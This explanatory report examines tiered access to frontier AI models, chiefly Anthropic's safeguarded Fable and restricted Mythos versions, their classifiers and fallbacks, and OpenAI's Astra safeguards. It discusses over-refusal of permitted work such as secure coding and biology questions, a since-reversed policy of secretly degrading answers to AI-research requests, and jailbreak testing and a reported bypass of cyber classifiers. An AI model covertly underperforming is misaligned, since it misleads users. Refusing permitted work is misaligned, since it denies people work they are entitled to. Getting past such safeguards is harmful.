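# Who can access the most capable AI systems: tiered release and the distribution of capability

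## What it means to have access to an AI model

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text and computer code by training on an enormous amount of text. The strongest models can now carry out long technical jobs with little supervision. The companies that train them decide who may use them and on what terms. Some companies publish a model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own computers and sell access to it. Some now also offer the same model on two sets of terms, one for the public and one for users they have vetted.

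Whether the public has broad access to the strongest AI systems depends a good deal on what "access" means. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and any paying customer can use it. Mythos 5.2 costs the same but lacks some of those safeguards, and an organisation has to apply for it and show that it does legitimate security or biomedical work. A member of the public and a vetted security team can therefore both use the strongest model Anthropic has released, but they cannot do the same things with it.

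### Models, products and weights

The underlying model is a trained network made up of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training. These numbers are of little use to most people until someone loads them onto suitable chips and builds a way to send the model requests. A product is the model plus all of that, together with accounts, prices, usage limits and any filters the developer adds. One model can therefore be used in several products. In the technical safety report for the June 2026 versions, Anthropic (2026) called Mythos 5, the restricted version, and Fable 5, the safeguarded version, "two configurations" of one new language model. They differ mainly in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for risky requests and, in Fable, pass them to a weaker model.

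With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls. People reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). The developer or partner can log what users do, limit how much they use, change the filters at any time and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and whoever has it can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

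Running a large open-weight model takes hardware that few people own. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for two leading open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced numerical precision, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the newer H200 chips, which cost about $256,000 in total. Paying a host to run the model is far cheaper. DeepSeek's own service charged $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). But as with any hosted model, the host can monitor use and refuse requests. Smaller models trained to imitate the large ones can run on a single chip or a personal computer, but they are less capable.

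### Five senses of "access"

Solaiman and colleagues argue that release, which determines whether a component is available, is different from access, which covers what people need in order to use it. They sort those needs into resources, technical usability and utility. A slightly finer division makes it easier to see who has the strongest systems, so this section follows one person through five conditions.

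1. The developer offers the model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 in its own apps, through its API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A model that a company uses only for its own work fails at this step for everyone outside.
2. The person is eligible. Developers set rules about age and country and, for restricted versions, about profession and purpose. Some block internet addresses from unsupported regions. Others rely on terms of use, which are hard to enforce.
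3. The person can afford it. Through the API, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. A long job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million comes to $120 at list price.
4. The person uses it. Plenty of people who could use a model never do, for want of skill, need or interest. Anthropic itself steers customers to a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work.
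5. The person gets the model's full ability on the task at hand. This is where the two versions part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page, states that many queries on biology and cybersecurity will get their answer from an Opus model instead.

A user's effective capability is what they can get done with a model after refusals, limits and hand-offs to weaker models. It varies between people with the same subscription. For example, safeguards may interrupt a virologist several times in a morning and never affect a novelist.

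A claim of broad access can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Anthropic's launch post describes Fable 5.2 as available to "all users". The plans listed on the product page (Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise) are all paid, so the model is offered to everyone, but people who cannot pay do not have access. By contrast, anyone can download the whole DeepSeek v3 model with no developer controlling access, but running it at home takes a quarter of a million dollars' worth of chips. User counts measure access only in the fourth sense. A hundred million people could have accounts while very few of them get a model's full ability in biology.

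### The gates, and why developers put them up

Five kinds of gate stand between a trained model and the people who might use it.

- Safeguards on the public version block some requests or send them to a weaker model.
- Vetting limits the restricted version to applicants whose identity, purpose and security the developer has checked.
- Government orders can stop a developer from serving some users or all of them, as US export controls did to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.
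- Prices, usage limits and shortages of computing power ration how much of a model each customer can use.
- Internal holdback means that a developer uses a model for its own work before releasing it, or never releases it.

The first reason developers give for limiting access is misuse. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class could give attackers help they could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. It also argued that the same question can be harmless from a security professional and dangerous from a criminal. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI also applied stricter safeguards to its November flagship and conceded that they may interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing.

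Anthropic also limited access in June because computing power was scarce. It expected demand for Fable 5 to be very high and hard to predict, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for about two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. It also feared that rivals would copy its models by training their own on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to do this for competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5 also routes requests that look like distillation to a weaker model.

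Some restrictions on access come from government orders rather than the developer's choice. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Anthropic had to pull earlier versions of both models under government directives. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a notice from that episode that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

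Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. Blocking distillation, for example, keeps dangerous abilities from spreading without safeguards, and it also protects Anthropic's sales. But each motive justifies a different kind of restriction. Fear of misuse justifies asking who the user is and what the work is for, while a shortage of chips justifies only a higher price or a queue. The case for keeping models internal is the least settled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

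### From staged release to structured access

Developers have held back language models for safety reasons since GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, as the reason for withholding the full model. Under what OpenAI called staged release, it published progressively larger versions so that people could study each before the next came out. It released a model with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University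 of Texas at Austin. Partners got the larger models early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, which in effect made them a small vetted tier.

The staged release of GPT-2 did inform OpenAI's decisions. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding is weak because OpenAI had watched public forums, where state-backed groups do not plan their work. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse could also mean either that the delay prevented harm or that there was little harm to prevent. Students had independently reproduced the model by then, and one group published its copy. Staged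 release changed only when people got access, and by the end of 2019 everyone could download the same GPT-2.

In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which developers let people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy it. Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, through filters, rules, monitoring and vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls. Both are far easier to enforce when the developer hosts the model, because users never hold a copy.

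Shevlane says that GPT-2 does not meet this definition. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it freely. He uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why withholding information is a blunt method. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

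Structured access also leaves the decisions with developers, who have products to sell. Shevlane gives two replies to this objection. He argues that open release lets each user run a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, so it does not share the power to set rules. He also argues that the weak do not always gain most when a tool spreads. If handcuffs become common, the police are still the ones who can lawfully use them, and an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. These are good points against the idea that openness spreads power by itself. They do less to defend the developer's control, and Shevlane accepts that sharing that power would take a wider system of governance, with regulators or independent bodies setting the standards.

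*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. The more open the release, the more deeply outsiders can study the system and the less its developer can control it. Looking at systems from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that large companies had moved toward the closed end after GPT-2. Because the scale describes how a developer ships a model, it barely distinguishes models such as Fable and Mythos, which customers both reach through hosted services. The two differ in whether the developer screens users, which Solaiman treats as a further choice available at several levels.

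### A proposal to tier access by capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access based on "proportionate accessibility", the principle that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to do serious harm. Tier 1, for learning, consists of small, deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, requires registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, and nobody outside may download the weights. Every use must be logged under a known identity so that it can be traced to someone accountable, and access must be revocable.

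A system's tier depends on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. It goes into the highest tier that any one of them indicates, so a model sold for classroom use but able to design pathogens would be in Tier 3. Toh and Jain also state the principle as an inequality, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). B is a ceiling that cannot rise as capability C, autonomy A or domain stakes D increase, and cannot fall as demonstrated safety S improves. They give B no numerical form, so the formula shows only the direction in which each factor can move the ceiling. They would transfer the job of setting the actual limits from developers to national AI safety institutes and an international standards body.

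The strongest evidence that supporters of tiered release offer concerns downloadable weights. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, which means that a safety test of the published model is little guide to how the copies in circulation behave. Supporters also concede that tiering concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless of the rules.

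The harder problem for the scheme is a product like Fable 5.2. Anthropic advertises it as able to run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents, and the ability to create such agents is enough to reach the top of Toh and Jain's autonomy scale. Its capability also points to Tier 3. Good safeguards would not move it to a lower tier, because demonstrated safety widens access only within a tier. Read literally, the rule would take Fable 5.2 away from ordinary subscribers and restrict it to vetted organisations. Anthropic is relying on the assumption that filters can make a frontier model safe enough to sell to people it has not vetted, and Toh and Jain's rules make almost no allowance for that.

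## How one model becomes a public version and a restricted version

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so any difference between them must come from the safeguards around the model. Classifiers account for most of that difference.

### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading activations, the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, trained as a classifier, for a second check. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Fable answers all other conversations normally.

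A blocked request goes to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At the June 2026 launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus answered in Fable's place. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, developers could choose to have blocked requests refused instead. The classifiers check the model's output as well as the request, so an innocent question can cause a fallback if the answer touches on a flagged area.

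When a classifier wrongly flags a student's biology question, a fallback still gives the student an answer from a good model, while a refusal would give none. The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1, the classifiers fired so consistently that the company judged the model's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable gave no help with those tasks beyond what an older model already offered. The same limit applies to honest users, so a security engineer who pays for Fable gets Opus on that kind of work.

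Anthropic can turn off safeguards one area at a time, so there is more than one restricted version. In June it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned a version for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. By September it could also sell some of the restricted model's ability without giving customers the model itself. Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it.

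### Why the flagged areas are so broad

In its launch post, Anthropic named three flagged areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It made the cybersecurity area and the biology and chemistry area much broader than the harms it feared, mainly because so much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories.

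| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
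| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, security training | Allow it; any blocks are probably mistakes |

Most of the problems arise in the second category. A penetration tester, whom a client hires to break into its own network, does much the same things as a criminal. Both may write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The difference is that the tester has the client's permission, which a classifier cannot confirm from the text alone.

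The line between the two dual-use categories also depends on whether models sold by other companies could find the same flaw. Anthropic gives an example in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Using a jailbreak to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have earned a high rating in December 2021, when the flaw was still unknown, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

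For Fable 5, Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology, whereas its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It did this because it worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research and because the models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, and they beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. That skill would help a company develop gene therapies but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an older example of this overlap, the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

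The other reason for the breadth was that, by Anthropic's estimate, waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for the company's research, told the news site Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that she expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway the "safety margin". It acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

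Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected any request even tangentially related to security, including one to read a blog post, SC Media reported. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so at launch the classifiers were flagging work that the written policy allowed.

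### Missed misuse and false positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier flags. Even an accurate classifier produces many false positives when nearly all requests are harmless. As an invented example, suppose Fable receives a million requests in a day, of which 1,000 are malicious and the rest are harmless.

| Invented classifier | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of all flags that fall on harmless requests |
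|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 99% of malicious requests, flags 1% of harmless ones | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Wide: catches 99.9%, flags 4% | 999 | 1 | 39,960 | 98% |
| Wide, then retrained: catches 99.9%, flags 0.6% | 999 | 1 | 5,994 | 86% |

The wide classifier stops nine more malicious requests than the narrow one and interrupts 29,970 more harmless ones. That tradeoff would be terrible for a spam filter but might be worthwhile if any of those nine requests could help someone build a biological weapon, which is roughly Anthropic's argument. Widening the margin catches more malicious requests only by flagging more harmless ones. Retraining the classifier to separate the two groups more accurately can reduce the number of harmless requests flagged without missing more malicious ones. Even so, six of every seven requests flagged in the last row come from legitimate users.

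Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. This average doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users. Everyone could get one occasionally, or one user in twenty could get them constantly. Since the classifiers go by subject, fallbacks must mostly affect people who work in the flagged subjects. At launch, for example, a biologist would have had little use of Fable for biology.

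The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks critics of the safeguards made the wrong comparison. Customers were never going to get Mythos, he argues, so the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. He still wants Anthropic to cut the rate to 1% and then 0.1%. He is surely right that the launch left ordinary customers better off, at least for those who could pay. But judging whether the public has broad access to the strongest systems means comparing what it gets with Mythos, and in that comparison every fallback to Opus is a shortfall in access.

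How much misuse gets past the classifiers is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in its most severe category, and described jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

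### How the boundary has moved

The first change after launch made the safeguards stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and their report led the US government to impose the June export controls. Anthropic tested the findings and concluded that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and put Fable back on sale on July 1. The company admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

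In August, by contrast, Anthropic changed its biology classifier to flag fewer requests. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules for which content to flag, and described the permitted uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic also sent the remaining flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

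The gain went mainly to people asking everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, what symptoms might mean or how cells work. Clinicians could also get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is an average, so a patient might notice a large improvement and a virologist none.

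Fable 5.1 brought a similar change to cybersecurity on September 1. Users at every access level could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form programmers write. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software ships, reasoning that defenders usually have the source code for their own programs while attackers often do not. It also continued to block requests to write exploits.

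According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios also repeated the 85% figure for biology and medicine. That figure probably refers to the August improvement rather than a further cut, since Anthropic shipped Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the fallbacks were part of why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

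ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, which differs slightly from a reduction in interventions. Interventions can fall because the classifier makes fewer mistakes or because Anthropic allows something it used to block. With Fable 5.1, the classifier flagged fewer of the defensive tasks that the policy had always permitted, and the policy also permitted more than before.

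Fable 5.1 still flagged harmless work more often than Opus 5 did. Anthropic said it kept a wider safety margin because the model had greater cyber ability. If the company continues this way, each stronger model will tend to launch with a wider margin, and its users will have to wait for the classifiers to improve.

Fable 5.2, released in November, seems to have left this arrangement mostly unchanged. The change to access that Anthropic announced was for Mythos, the restricted version, where it had recently expanded the two verification programmes through which organisations apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the two versions still differed only in their safeguards, as in earlier releases.

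### The dispute over AI research requests

Fable 5 launched with a fourth flagged area, requests for help with building frontier language models, which Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page system card. These included requests about the software used to train large models and the design of AI chips. When the system detected such a request, it weakened Fable's answer without telling the user and did not fall back to Opus. Anthropic listed three methods for weakening answers: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, and lightly retraining a small part of it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original passage.

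The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also notes that the company's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. A heading elsewhere in the document refers to the measures as "competitive use safeguards", which weakens the case that they were purely about safety.

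People who often disagree with one another fiercely criticised the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called degrading research answers without telling the user "shockingly hostile". He also thought it greatly strengthened the argument that companies use safety talk to justify monopolistic behaviour, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that sabotaging everyone else who tried the same would let the frontier advance anyway while increasing the imbalance of power.

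Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised within about a day of the launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard let the company aim more narrowly, release the model sooner and produce very few false positives, but it now considered this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged AI research requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology do. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

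This settled the most serious complaint, which was about honesty. Researchers who do not know that a model is performing below its full ability may blame their own idea when an experiment fails, or publish a misleading measurement of what the model can do. With a visible fallback, they can at least switch to another tool. Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly, though he thought the damage to trust remained.

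The restriction stayed in place, and Howard's objection still applied. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with its own. The comparison is fair with respect to competition, but it leaves out Anthropic's claim that faster AI development is itself dangerous. That claim, though, would also seem to apply to Anthropic's own use of the model.

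### How OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also uses classifiers, but for Astra it put more of its new effort into training the model to refuse. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

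The share of requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% would be worrying if refusals were the only defence. The classifiers and OpenAI's later review of suspicious activity are meant to catch what the model lets through. The 8.5% cannot be compared with the zero that Anthropic's partner found for Fable, because the two companies used different tests.

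OpenAI also varies the safeguards by account. It trained Astra so that the company can adjust how readily the model refuses, and Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). Two people on the same plan can therefore get different answers to the same question. In principle this uses information better than Anthropic's approach of flagging by subject, since most people who ask about security are harmless and OpenAI can spare them the extra refusals. Its fairness depends on how well OpenAI identifies risky accounts, because a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake pays the same price for a more restricted model.

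The last layer monitors the model as well as the user. Whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer, classifiers check its reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised and can stop the task. In ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running jobs and jobs with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A user could lose hours of work this way, whereas a Fable fallback usually reduces quality somewhat. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers at first, so Astra too has a public version and a less restricted one.

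### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the condition that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, whatever the subject of the request, including traffic that came through other companies' platforms. A classifier checking one conversation can miss an attack spread across many. Stored records let the company look for the pattern afterwards and also help it find false positives. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time a person viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

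This meant that a business whose rules forbade outside storage of its data could not use Fable at all, even for harmless work. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written for corporate technology buyers, also raised the concern that data kept for safety monitoring might become visible to governments.

Customers complained about data retention, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September release as partly a response. Under the planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would retain nothing, and the records would sit in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls entirely. ITPro reported that the company expected to roll it out to enterprise customers later in 2026. Detecting attacks that unfold over many conversations will be difficult when Anthropic no longer holds the records, and will presumably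 require running some of the checks on the customer's side.

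## How much capability the public version gives up

At the June launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in the 95% or more of sessions that had no fallback. This is almost true by definition, because the two share the same weights and should perform alike when no classifier triggers a fallback to a substitute model. The capability the public gives up depends on how often the classifiers trigger one, whose work they affect, and how much worse the substitute is at that work.

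### Scores for both versions

Anthropic usually publishes one score per test for Fable and Mythos together. In its results for the November models, it gives a separate Mythos score only where Fable's safeguards interfered. Most of the coding, computer-use and office-work tests have no separate Mythos score, which suggests that the safeguards had little effect on Fable's performance there. Two tests allow a direct comparison. In both, the model works at a computer's command line and a program checks its output.

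| Test | Content | Safeguarded version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research work | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | Mythos 5.2: 75.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks, many in hard engineering and computational science | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The same | Fable 5: 42% | Mythos 5: 45% |

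The 0.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science amounts to half of one task. For the September models, Anthropic put the standard error on this test (roughly, how far a score might move by chance) at 3.5 to 4.5 points. Most of that error comes from the choice of tasks, because each model solves two-thirds of them either almost always or almost never. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, so some of the error should cancel out when they are compared, but half a task is still too small to count as a measurable difference.

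The 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably real, since it comes to more than three of the 66 tasks and is about twice the combined standard error of the two scores. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper public model, scored 52.3%. Mythos 5.1 beat it by 8.6 points and Fable 5.1 by only 3.5, so the safeguards removed more than half of the new model's lead.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards reacting to tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. That may not be the whole explanation, because the test includes computational biology, which could have set off the biology classifier. But these are mostly the sort of engineering problems for which Anthropic sells Fable.

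The gap is widest in offensive hacking. At launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its cyber tests with the system set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable made no progress, although nobody was trying to get around the classifiers. For the November release, Anthropic published cybersecurity and protein-design scores for the restricted Mythos 5.2 but not for the public Fable 5.2, even though the two versions differ most in these areas.

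### What outside testers found

Anyone who tests Fable has to decide how to score a task that the classifiers interrupt. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a desktop computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for each interrupted task. On its other main tests, it let Opus 4.8 finish the interrupted cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finish the biology ones, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which adds that this probably lowered Fable's scores.

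How testers handle refusals can greatly change a model's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Its score on the company's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

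Customers could get results like either GPQA score, since developers who use the API get refusals unless they set up the fallback. The higher score also shows that Opus 4.8 can answer most of these questions, so users lose very little from a fallback on a test like this.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests. It recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2% of tasks in its tests of professional work. The table also includes figures collected by The Batch and one from Anthropic's September system card.

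| Version | Work tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% of tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Office and online tasks using many software tools (Toolathlon) | 3.4% of attempts |
| Fable 5 | Hard questions across academic subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Long jobs for AI agents, including scientific ones (Agents' Last Exam) | About 35% of tasks |
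| Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | Nearly 100% |
| Fable 5 | Rebuilding a program from its compiled form (ProgramBench) | 100% |

The last row is surprising because rebuilding a program is ordinary software engineering in many companies. The classifiers presumably reacted to the compiled file.

Results from Agents' Last Exam give some idea of how much capability the public version loses. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished itself. When the safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, not much above the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored on its own. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%, slightly higher than Fable 5's rate even on the tasks it finished itself.

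None of these testers could run Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to them. Their results show how often Opus replaces Fable and how that affects the score. The public has to rely on Anthropic, and on the fact that the weights are identical, for the claim that Fable otherwise matches Mythos.

### What a 95% average can conceal

An overall fallback rate of under 5% can still mean that some groups of users have a fallback in most of their sessions. In an invented example, security and life-science professionals account for 4% of Fable sessions and have a fallback in 90% of them, while everyone else has a fallback in 1% of sessions. The overall rate is then 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 4.6%, so Anthropic could truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions ran without a fallback.

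Anthropic's launch post does not break the rate down by profession. The outside tests come closest by sorting fallbacks by subject. They are good evidence that the burden is uneven, but they do not measure how many people bear it or how much of their working day it affects.

The average fallback rate can also fall without anyone gaining access. A virologist who keeps getting Opus instead of Fable will eventually select Opus from the start, or cancel, and her sessions then disappear from the Fable statistics.

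Sessions are also an imprecise unit, because a session counts as a fallback session whether Opus answered one minor question or did most of the work. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request can set off the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and the model's saved memory, so a user can trigger a fallback with material they never typed. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, it measured output instead of sessions and found that the fallback models produced about 4% of it.

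The 95% figure also dates from June, and Anthropic has since tightened the classifiers once and loosened them twice. The overall fallback rate is probably lower now, at least for biology. But because the August change mainly helped people with everyday questions, professional researchers must account for a larger share of the remaining fallbacks.

### A formula for one user

The same quantities can be combined into an estimate of one person's effective capability:

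E = Σ_d w_d [(1 − f_d) s_d + f_d b_d]

Here d is a field of work, such as software or virology, and Σ adds up the results across all of a person's fields. The weight w_d is the share of the person's work in that field, and the weights add up to 1. The fallback rate f_d is the share of that work that goes to the weaker fallback model. In each field, the strongest model scores s_d and the fallback model scores b_d.

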